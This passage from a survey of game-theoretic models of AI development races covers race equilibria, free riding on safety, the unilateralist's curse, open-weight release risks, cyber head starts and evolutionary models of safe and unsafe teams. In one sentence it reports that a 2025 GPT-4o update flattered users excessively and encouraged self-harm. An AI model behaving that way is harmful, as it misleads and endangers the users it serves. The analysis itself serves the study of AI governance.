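Polborn (2025) got a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, published a year before the model of the AGI race he wrote with two co-authors. In his 2025 model, each of *N* developers decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any developer crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the developers compete for a prize, and those with stronger technologies are more likely to win.

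All developers end up equally lax. The laxest developer alone determines the risk, so a stricter one reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Everyone abandoning all restraint is therefore always one equilibrium, much as mutual haste was in the earlier assurance game. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium. In it, a developer without rivals would stay within the range known to be safe. Two developers take risks, but each takes less risk as more developers join, provided that their gain from winning is no greater than their loss from a catastrophe.

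In Polborn's worked example, the risk of catastrophe grows in proportion to looseness and comes to

1 / (1 + [*N*²/(*N* − 1)] × [(1 + *v*/*N*)/(*av*)])

where *v* is the value of winning compared with the cost of a catastrophe, and *a* is how strongly the contest favours the strongest technology. With *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 3, the risk is 6.7% for two developers, 6.1% for three and 2.6% for ten.

The figure for ten developers is too low because the formula only ensures that no single developer would gain from a small change. At a risk of 2.6%, one of the ten would gain by doubling its looseness, which would raise the risk to 5.2% but its chance of winning from 10% to 47%. If developers must not gain from larger changes either, the safest equilibrium for ten has a risk of about 3.4%. If even a small advantage is nearly decisive (*a* = 30), the risk is 42% with two developers and about 34% with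 ten. Extra developers still reduce the risk, but by less than the formula implies.

The contrast with *Racing to the Precipice* arises because, in that paper's model, a careless team adds to the danger only if it wins, so it has less to fear from its own carelessness when it has more rivals. In Polborn's model, every developer uses what it has built, so whoever goes furthest adds to the risk whether or not it wins. A catastrophe also hurts that developer just as badly when there are nine other victims as when there is one. The reward for going further does shrink, because a small step is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

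Polborn's result depends on newcomers being no more eager to win than the existing developers, since the most eager developer sets the level of risk for all. Suppose a race between two developers with *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 3 grows to ten, and one newcomer values winning three times as much as the others. The risk then rises from 6.7% to about 9%. Each additional newcomer makes it more likely that at least one will be more eager to win than the existing developers.

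### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a danger, however terrible, does not stop a race if everyone would share the disaster.

Two players can each deploy AGI, at a cost *I*. It is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intended, with probability *p*. In that case it is worth *V*, of which the player that deployed first (the leader) keeps everything except a share *S* that goes to the other player (the follower). If the AGI is not aligned, both lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

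- Leader: *p*(1 − *S*)*V* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *pSV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A player deploys once leading has a higher payoff than following. The term with *D* is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out, and the player deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/(*p*(1 − 2*S*)). Without a rival, it would wait until deployment had a positive expected payoff, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/(*p*(1 − *S*)). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

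With *p* = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *S* = 0, a player facing a rival deploys once AGI is worth 12.5, whether a disaster costs 100 or 1,000. It does so even though it expects a loss at any value below 37.5 in the first case and below 262.5 in the second. According to Tan, the cost of a disaster, *D*, also cancels out with more than two players, so a second developer is enough to create the problem.

The danger grows if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI would be aligned with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. The possibility of disaster again affects the player's decision, but now gives it a reason to hurry, because deploying first seems to make the world safer. With *D* = 100, the player deploys at 6.25 instead of 12.5.

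All this assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan argues that the first to reach AGI would dominate its rivals economically and militarily. In the example with *D* = 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets 40% of the value. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Developers a few months behind the frontier still find plenty of users today, which gives some support to the doubt about the benefits. This is weak evidence about AGI, though, because self-improvement, which Tan expects, could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

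The cancellation also depends on the rival deploying immediately, and just as dangerously, if the player holds back. If holding back might persuade the rival to wait too, the follower's payoff would include less of the danger and *D* would matter again. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the players decide before the race whether to hold back. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Which model fits depends on whether developers can still influence one another, and Tan assumes that they no longer can.

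### Firms that compete on safety

Most companies that use AI are not trying to be first to AGI. A travel agency, for example, may use a chatbot to answer customers, and its reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several such firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then pay for any further safety training they want and compete for customers.

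Accidents cost a firm money, and more training data makes them rarer. A firm therefore aims for a certain total of safety data, counting its own and the useful part of the provider's. This target is the (1 + *β*)th root of *βbA*/*λ*, where *β* is how quickly data reduces accidents, *b* is how much accidents cost the firm, *A* is how strongly its profit depends on its costs, and *λ* is the price of more data.

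Competition pushes the safety target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from the others. Customers who switch add to that firm's profit but not to the industry's total. With *m* firms, each firm's incentive to reduce accidents is (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*) times the industry's, where *γ* runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

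This does not mean that each firm spends more when others join. Rivals also cut into its profits, which leaves it with fewer sales to protect. For *γ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, Tsoy's formulas give:

| Competing firms | Each firm's safety target (two firms = 100) | Amount above the most profitable level for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 15% |
| 5 | 83 | 53% |
| 10 | 67 | 100% |

With ten firms, each aims for twice the safety that would maximize their combined profit, but only two-thirds of what each of two firms would aim for. Tsoy therefore supports the claim that competing firms choose more safety than a cartel of the same firms would, but not the claim that adding firms makes each one more careful. Safety above the level that maximizes combined profit may still be too low for the public, because neither a single firm nor the industry as a whole counts harm to customers that doesn't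 reduce its own profit.

The provider's incentives are different because its safety training helps every firm at once, so the return on it grows with the number of firms. If there are enough firms, the provider does all the safety training, and total safety rises as more join. But the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges a subscription and gets half of what each firm gains, and the useful amount of its data grows with the square root of the total. Then, as long as the firms add some training of their own, the provider aims for only a quarter of the level that would maximise industry profit. The firms would be willing to pay it together to do more, but each bargains separately.

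More providers would not change these levels much. Tsoy argues that they would mainly lower fees, provided that switching between them has some cost. Publishing weights makes more difference. A firm that adapts an open-weight model itself generally ends up with less total safety, because no provider adds training that all users share.

### What decides whether rivals make a developer more careful

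Tsoy's firms take business from their rivals by having fewer accidents, while Gan's labs do so by arriving sooner. In Gan's main case, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and the risk with three labs is 75%. That risk would fall to 49% if a head start were half as decisive, and to 12% if it made no difference. The effect is smaller when Gan assumes a lower risk at full speed, of 25%. Removing the race for the prize then closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common pace, compared with 91% in the main case. Even so, good evidence on how long a lead lasts and how much it earns would probably do more to settle this disagreement than another model.

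The firms in Tsoy's model also bear the losses from their own accidents, and the model covers only errors short of catastrophe. For example, a travel agency loses customers when its chatbot misbehaves. After a catastrophe that ruins everyone, the developer responsible is no worse off than its rivals, which is why *D* cancels out in Tan's model. Many harms fall between these two cases. An accident that turns the public against AI would do the most harm to the developer that caused it, but all the others would also lose some business.

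As with the earlier charge on haste, much depends on detection. If a firm paid for only a quarter of the chatbot harm it now pays for, its safety target in the example above would fall by half. Work to prevent catastrophes is even harder to reward, because customers cannot see whether a lab has done it. Making that work visible might help, but publishing everything about a developer might not. In *Racing to the Precipice*, showing teams their rivals' skill as well as their own can lower the risk when skill matters little, but raises it when skill matters a lot. A rule that reveals progress as well as precautions could therefore increase the danger.

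A company can be in both situations at once. It may have strong reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers and weak ones to slow down its research, so its spending on everyday safety is weak evidence of how it will behave in a race. The race models better describe the dozen or so developers near the frontier, and most of those models predict that another competitor increases the danger. Someone who adapts a published model from half a year ago has little to gain from being first. Tsoy's market describes that developer fairly well if the model can only do everyday harm. If the model could help someone cause a disaster, the closest match is Gan's case in which every new lab brings its own hazard, and the danger grows with the number of developers even if none of them is racing.

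## When can one careless developer undo the caution of the rest?

How much difference a developer's care makes depends on how its efforts combine with those of other developers. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a city's defences. If everyone adds stones to the same wall, its strength depends on the total. If the wall varies in height, attackers climb over the lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

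### The least, the total or the best effort

In Varian's model, a developer pays *c* for each unit of effort and gains *v* if the system does not fail. Its expected payoff is *P*(*F*)*v* − *cx*, where *x* is its own effort, *F* is everyone's combined effort, and *P*(*F*) is the chance that the system does not fail. Each extra unit of combined effort raises that chance by less than the one before.

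| What counts | Combined effort *F* | Who makes an effort | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effort | min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Everyone, at the level of the least willing | Withholding dangerous weights |
| Total effort | *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | Only the developer with the highest *v*/*c* | Patching software |
| Best effort | max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Only the developer with the highest *v*/*c* | Publishing a safety technique |

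When the outcome depends on developers' total effort, they free-ride, meaning that they benefit from the work of others. Each would add effort until another unit was no longer worth it to them. The developer with the highest *v*/*c* stops last, and by then the total is higher than any other developer would find worthwhile, so the others do nothing. Patching software roughly fits this case, because each fix removes a flaw that attackers could have used, whoever writes it. In a single company's network, though, one unpatched machine may be enough to let attackers in.

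When the result depends on the least careful developer, a developer who does less lowers the result for itself too, so it can't free-ride. But it also gains nothing by doing more than the least careful developer. Any common level of effort is an equilibrium, from zero up to the level that the developer with the lowest *v*/*c* would choose. Suppose five developers each have a model that could help someone build a weapon. Even if four lock theirs away, the fifth can still release its model on the internet. As in the earlier assurance game, the others then have little reason to hold back. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agree that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. By that standard, releasing a second, similar model is much easier to defend than releasing the first.

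When the best effort counts, one developer can do the work for everyone by finding and publishing a good safety technique, but each may wait for another to do it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, found that people tend to provide too little under all three rules, with the largest shortfall when the best effort counts and the smallest when the least effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same ranking of free riding in experiments where people contributed in turn.

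Developers have some reason to publish safety work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points to research that even competitors would have an interest in sharing. But a published technique protects people only where developers use it, so all developers may need to adopt what one diligent developer found. The 2026 edition of the Consensus notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

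Adding developers has opposite effects under these rules. Suppose every developer values success at 1, the chance of success is 1 − *e*^(−*F*), and each developer's cost per unit of effort is a random number between 0 and 0.6. Varian's conditions then give these average chances that the system holds, assuming the safest equilibrium when the least effort counts:

| Developers | Total or best effort counts | Least effort counts | Least effort counts, developers choose jointly |
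|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 11 | 95% | 45% | 70% |

A larger group is more likely to include a developer who finds effort very easy, and also one who finds it very burdensome. If all developers faced the same burden and gained the same benefit, adding more of them would do no harm under the least-effort rule, and the safest equilibrium would match the choice they would make jointly. The harm comes from the differences between developers, which are large in AI.

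Varian also considers what happens when one developer acts before the other. If the outcome depends on the lower of their two efforts, the first can safely set a high standard, because the second will match it, up to the level that the less willing of the two would choose. If it depends on their total effort, the first may do nothing and leave the work to the second. A leading lab's public promise is therefore more likely to influence what others release than to get them to patch software.

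### How small risks add up

Even careful developers can have accidents. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *q* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1%, this chance is 4.9% for five developers and 63% for 100. To reduce it to 1% for 100 developers, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.01%.

One careless developer can account for most of the total risk. If four developers have a yearly risk of 0.1% each and a fifth has 5%, the total is 5.4%. If the careful four halve their risk, the total falls only to 5.2%. If the fifth instead cuts its risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 0.5%.

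*Safety and performance with competing managers* describes another prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer is tempted to take a risk that could leave both with nothing. Two developers each get 1 if both play safe. Taking the risk triples a developer's own payoff but adds an independent 50% chance that both get nothing. A developer who takes the risk alone expects 1.5 and leaves the other with an expected 0.5. If both take it, the chance of avoiding disaster is only a quarter, so each expects 0.75.

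The arithmetic changes if one hidden flaw would make both developers fail or neither. If both take the risk, each then has a 50% chance of a payoff of 3, or 1.5 on average. The pair would now prefer shared recklessness to shared caution, although people outside the game might disagree.

Shared causes, such as a base model that many developers build on, make disasters rarer but larger. Suppose 100 developers each have a 1% yearly risk:

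- If their failures are independent, at least one fails in 63% of years, but the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is below one in a million.
- If half of each developer's risk comes from a cause they all share, at least one fails in about 40% of years.
- If the whole risk comes from the shared cause, nothing happens in 99% of years, and in the remaining 1% all 100 fail.

Each case averages about one failure a year. The shared cause makes people safer if a single failure is catastrophic, and less safe if society can cope with one failure at a time but not with 100 at once.

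### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer can undo the caution of the rest without being careless or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each member estimates the action's value, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors cancel out on average, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in larger groups.

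Suppose that publishing a model would be harmful by one standard deviation of the developers' errors. Each then has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that at least one does so follows from the same formula as before:

| Developers able to publish | Harmful by one standard deviation | Harmful by two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
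| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% |

With many developers, a bad release becomes likely even if nearly all of them recognise it as bad. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this argument to AI companies and concludes that good intentions would not be enough, even if the companies had no incentive to cut corners. The figures depend on the assumption that developers err independently. If they all read the same test results and share the same blind spots, one of them is less likely to release something the others would hold back, but anyone is also less likely to notice a mistake they all make.

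Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each member should be less willing to act alone, so that the group is no longer biased towards action.

Developers can pool their evidence before deciding, which may resolve their disagreement. But they may not know who else has the same ability, and the evidence itself may be dangerous to share.

A developer can set a higher threshold for acting by asking what its estimate would be worth if everyone else had already decided against acting. In an example where the true values of possible actions vary as much as the errors in estimating them, two developers should act only on estimates above 0.54 standard deviations, and four only on estimates above 1. With four developers and a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of them publishes the harmful model in the table's middle column falls from 50% to 9%. A model that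 is beneficial by the same amount is still published 94% of the time. The developers don't need to communicate, but each needs a rough idea of how many others there are.

**Deferring to a group decision.** Developers can keep their own opinions but follow a law, a vote or some other agreed procedure. If five developers vote, a majority wrongly favours the harmful release 3% of the time, whereas if each decides alone, at least one releases it 58% of the time. Similarly, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

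A vote helps only if the developers obey it. If one of the five publishes whenever its own estimate is positive, the risk is at least 16% again. Choosing the voters is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to do it, so a vote among those who could carry it out is skewed in its favour. A vote among frontier labs would leave out everyone who decided that building such a lab was too dangerous.

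### One veto can block a good release

Requiring everyone's consent is also unsafe, because one mistaken developer can then block a beneficial release. If a release would be beneficial by one standard deviation, each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly opposing it. If any of five developers can veto it, the chance of wrongly blocking it is 58%, compared with 3% under a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council as a body in which one member can stop what the others think is right.

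The deeper objection to the principle of conformity is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They admit that history may not support conformity, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good because past societies were too deferential. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats their admission as a reason to reject the principle.

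In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions often handle overoptimism already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. The curse matters most when no later check would catch the error, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. Armstrong thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would combine all three.

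This seems right to both supporters and methodical sceptics of conformity only if the action is hard to undo, so how a developer releases a model matters a great deal.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI can't recall those copies, watch how people use them or ban anyone who misuses them. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

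Developers can reconsider a decision to withhold a model's weights, but they can't reverse a release, so each new review adds to the risk that a harmful model is published. If five developers each review a release four times, with fresh errors each time, the risk is the same as if 20 developers each reviewed it once. When the harm is twice the standard deviation of the developers' errors, the risk rises from 11% with one review each to 37% with four. Developers probably repeat some of their earlier errors, so the actual increase would be smaller.

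Casper and colleagues suggest releasing in stages, starting with limited access, so that a developer can discover problems while it can still change its mind. Safeguards in published weights may also be worth having even though experts can remove them. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that they can deter casual misuse, though they somewhat inconvenience legitimate users.

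### When a few months are enough

Even if somebody will eventually publish a dangerous ability, caution by the others can still delay it. In cyber security, open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months. AISI calls this gap preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up.

Commey calculates how often such a head start works. Defenders must finish deploying a protection before the public release and before attackers get a similar ability in some other way, such as by stealing weights or distilling a closed model. If both times are random with constant hazards, the chance of success is

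[*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*)] × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the defenders' deployment rate per year, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it endless would barely help.

For attackers who take a year on average to find a substitute, the formula gives:

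| Defenders' average time to deploy | Four-month head start | Seven-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 92% |
| 4 months | 55% | 68% |
| 12 months | 24% | 34% |

Many companies are probably near the middle row. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Tuskira that a working fix reaches a company's systems three to five months after a flaw is privately reported. Some flaws are never fixed. SecurityWeek, citing Verizon's 2026 breach report, puts the median time for full patching at 43 days, but organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be used by attackers.

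Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could secure important software. Judging by one test, this head start lasted about four months. By August the open-weight GLM-5.3 was available, and Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it produced working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

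Well-funded teams used the head start well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Volunteer maintainers had more trouble. By late May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Tuskira counted about 25 verified flaws a day but only 1.5 credited repairs. At that rate, six months would produce about 270 fixes, while Anthropic expected its scans to have turned up nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. Doubling the repair rate would then help as much as doubling the head start.

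The later figures look worse but are hard to interpret. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by November, with only 217 marked as fixed, 15 of them since September. Maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, and some findings are duplicates or mistakes. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck also knew of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic, so the large backlog has not yet led to many known attacks.

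Withholding a model can favour attackers if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If attackers need six months on average to find one and defenders need two years, then after a year of restriction 14% of attackers would still lack the ability, compared with 61% of defenders. Publishing at the start would therefore have helped a much larger share of defenders than of attackers. Commey stresses that this doesn't settle whether to publish, because publishing also helps casual attackers who have no other way to get the ability, and nobody can take back a published model.

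A head start is therefore most useful when it reaches the defenders who would otherwise be slowest. OpenAI tried to give them one with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the company restricted the model to vetted customers, sent maintainers proposed patches along with 304 critical findings, and backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Proposed patches help when too few people are available to write fixes, but somebody still has to test and install them. For a danger that has no patch, such as a model that makes it easier to build a weapon, a head start of a few months may only postpone the harm.

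## How do safe and unsafe practices spread among developers?

In the models so far, developers work out which choice benefits them most. A developer may instead copy a competitor that seems to be doing well, including any shortcuts it takes. Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when players behave like this. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) traces the field to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 study of contests between animals. How well a strategy does depends on how many others use it, so a practice that benefits the few developers who first adopt it can harm everyone once it is common.

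### A race between teams that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to AI. In its model, two teams race to complete *W* steps and win a prize *B*. A safe team completes one step per round and pays for its precautions. An unsafe team avoids that cost and completes *s* steps per round, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Teams that finish together split the prize. In every round, the two teams also share a small income from the products they already sell.

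Take a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps, a speed of 1.5 for unsafe teams and a 60% chance of disaster. Two safe teams finish together and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe team with a safe rival wins the whole prize after about 67 rounds. That is 150 per round, or 60 after allowing for the risk. Leaving out the small income from products, the payoffs are:

| A team's practice | Its rival's practice | Average payoff per round |
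|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 |

Now suppose there are 100 teams, which race in pairs. Now and then a team compares its average payoff with another team's and copies that team's practice with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*βd*))

where *d* is how much more the other team earns and *β* is how strongly teams respond to the difference. If 99 teams are safe and one tries being unsafe, the unsafe team averages 60 and the others just under 50. With *β* = 0.1, a safe team that compares itself with the unsafe one copies it 74% of the time. As the practice spreads, everyone's payoff falls, but safe teams always earn less than unsafe ones. Eventually all 100 teams are likely to be unsafe and earn 30 each.

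Safety is better for the teams as a group if two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones, which happens when the risk, *p*, is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safety tends to spread only if it does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk is between the two, teams tend to copy unsafe practices even though they would all earn more if they were all safe.

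Retaliation doesn't help here. Han and colleagues added teams that start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round, and the thresholds stayed the same. By the time such a team responds, its unsafe rival is half a step ahead, and the team never catches up.

Adding teams makes safety much harder to sustain, because one unsafe team beats any number of safe ones. With *N* teams in each race, safety spreads only if the risk *p* is above 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. Adding teams doesn't change the level of risk above which they would be better off being safe.

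| Teams in each race | Teams are better off if all are safe | Safety spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 33% risk | above 78% risk |
| 3 | above 33% | above 88% |
| 5 | above 33% | above 94% |
| 10 | above 33% | above 98% |

### Whose losses count

Han and colleagues call the region below the lower threshold the "innovation zone", because unsafe teams there earn more than safe ones even when everybody is unsafe. This conclusion depends on two assumptions.

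One assumption is that finishing sooner is valuable in itself. Payoffs are averaged per round, so two unsafe teams that split the same prize after 67 rounds instead of 100 count as 50% better off, before allowing for risk. If teams cared only about the size of the prize, finishing sooner would gain them nothing as a group, and they would be better off all being safe if there were any risk of disaster. Unsafe practices would still spread at disaster risks of up to 67%.

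The other assumption is that only the teams' own payoffs matter, although an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also destroys some or all of what a safe rival has earned. When the prize was large and could be won soon, this changed neither threshold, because a safe team with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little else for a disaster to destroy.

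That answers the objection only for harm to competitors, and only up to the amount they earned in the race. Suppose the public also loses *h* times as much from a disaster as the careless team does. Safety is then better for the teams and the public combined when *p* is above (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*). If the public loses nine times as much as the team, this threshold falls from 33% to about 3%. The teams don't bear the extra loss, so safety still spreads only when *p* is above 78%, and in most of the innovation zone developers now copy a harmful practice.

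### When the prize is far away

If the race takes a million steps instead of 100, the same prize adds almost nothing to a team's payoff per round, and the income from existing products matters most. In Han and colleagues' main example, two teams share a market worth 4 per round, and precautions cost each team 1. Before allowing for disasters, each team gets 1 per round if both take precautions and 2 if neither does. Both are better off taking precautions if the risk of disaster is above 50%.

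Retaliation now works, because being half a step behind hardly matters in a race this long. Teams that start safe and then copy their rival can spread when the risk exceeds 25%. Between 25% and 50%, teams end up more cautious than is good for their own earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking.

The 25% figure depends on an odd feature of the payoffs, in which a team that retaliates never suffers a disaster even though it too is unsafe for almost the whole race. When Han and colleagues let a disaster wipe out both teams' earnings, the figure rises to 50% and this kind of excess caution disappears.

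Detection can also make teams too cautious. Suppose customers have a 50% chance in each round of finding out that a team is unsafe, and refuse to buy its product in that round if they do. Safe practices then spread however small the risk of disaster is. But when the risk is below 33%, the teams would earn more if they were all unsafe. Detection makes little difference in the short race, because losing some sales matters little to a team about to win a huge prize.

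The short race seems to fit frontier developers who expect AGI soon and think that the first to build it will take most of the gains. The long race better fits companies that adapt published models and depend on monthly sales. Fines on current sales may therefore influence those companies but barely affect frontier developers.

### Penalties and rewards between competitors

A penalty matters in a short race if it slows the careless team down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studied teams that penalise or reward one another. A safe team might report a careless rival to the authorities or refuse to work with it, and might share knowledge or staff with a careful one. Either response takes time, which slows the safe team.

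Suppose a penalty slows the team imposing it and its unsafe rival by the same amount, *d*. In a race of 100 steps, teams that penalise unsafe rivals can then spread if *p* is above roughly 1 − 1/(3*s* − 2*d*). For *s* = 1.5, a slowdown of 1 lowers this threshold from 78% to about 60%. A slowdown of 1.5 or more stops both teams and lowers it to 33%, so a penalty can work even if it slows the team imposing it as much as its target. However, safe teams that never penalise anyone do just as well while everyone is safe, and if enough of them replace the teams that do penalise, unsafe practices can return.

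A penalty suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low enough to justify speed and the penalty slows the unsafe team a lot but the team imposing it only a little. For example, suppose the risk of disaster is 10%, and a penalty slows an unsafe team by 1 and the safe team imposing it by 0.3. The unsafe team's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the safe team's from 1 to 0.7, so the safe team wins. Other teams copy it, and everybody ends up with 50 per round. If all had been unsafe, they would have averaged 67.5. As before, whether this is a real loss depends on how much a disaster would harm the public.

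Rewards avoid this problem. A team that rewards safe rivals can gain ground against unsafe teams if *p* is above

1 − (1 + *gain* − *cost*)/(3*s*)

where *gain* is how much faster the reward makes the other team and *cost* is how much it slows the giver. With a gain of 3 and a cost of 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. But a team that gives rewards always loses to a safe team that accepts them and gives nothing back. Generous teams therefore stay rare, and their main effect is to help other safe teams replace unsafe ones. If the risk is low, unsafe teams soon take over again, and the reward has done no lasting damage to innovation.

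In the region where safety is better but doesn't spread, penalties usually reduce unsafe practices at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver considerably but speed up the recipient by much more. Han and colleagues therefore favour penalties where regulators can tell early on that the risk is high, and rewards where nobody knows how high it is. That advice is less convincing when the worst case is a catastrophe, because too little caution could then do irreversible harm, while too much would cause some delay.

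### Promises that developers can refuse to make

Regulators could avoid estimating the risk by penalising only developers that break a safety pledge. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model this approach in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Each team decides before a race whether to pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. A rival or an outside institution then penalises any team that breaks its pledge, but a team that refused to pledge can be unsafe without punishment.

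This works because teams willing to pledge act unsafely when their rival refuses, so a team that refuses never races a safe rival that has pledged. Ignoring the small loss from making a pledge, the refusing team always gets the payoff of a race between two unsafe teams, while two teams that keep a pledge get the payoff of a race between two safe ones. Pledging does better exactly when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is also the threshold above which safety is better for the teams as a group.

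The simulations mostly agree with this. When rivals penalise each other, openly unsafe teams dominate at low risk. At intermediate risk, teams that pledge to be safe and punish those who break their pledges take over, and at high risk most teams are safe without needing to pledge. Where unsafe practices would otherwise spread too far, pledges with penalties generally reduce them more than penalties alone. Results are similar when an institution imposes the penalties.

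The weakness of pledges is that teams can break them. When a penalty slows both the cheat and its honest rival by 1, the rival stops but the cheat keeps moving, so some teams that pledge and then cheat survive. If the penalty slows the rival by only 0.3, the rival overtakes the cheat. Penalties also require someone to notice the cheating, which always happens in the model.

Han and colleagues studied pledges only between two teams. They expect larger groups to behave similarly but left group pledges for later work. That expectation needs testing, because it is much harder to keep five or ten teams safe than two. If one team in a group of ten refused to pledge, the other nine could be forced to choose between losing the race and abandoning their precautions.

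### Developers with many connections

The models so far assume that every team is equally likely to meet every other. Real developers compete more with some companies than with others, and a few compete with many. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the race on networks of 100 to about 1,000 teams. Each team races against its neighbours and sometimes copies one with a higher total payoff.

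On a grid where every team had four neighbours, the results were almost the same as without a network. On networks where most teams had a few connections and a handful had very many, fewer teams were unsafe under the conditions where copying normally undermines safety. The improvement was larger when a team's neighbours were often connected to each other, but copying still undermined safety to some extent.

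The likely reason is that teams copy a well-connected neighbour because its total earnings are high. If the risk is 50%, an unsafe team at the centre of a cluster first gets 75 per round from each safe neighbour, but this falls to 37.5 as its neighbours copy it. A safe team in the same position gets 50 from each neighbour that copies it. The central team's earnings therefore depend on the practice its neighbours copy from it, and in the long run it earns more by being safe.

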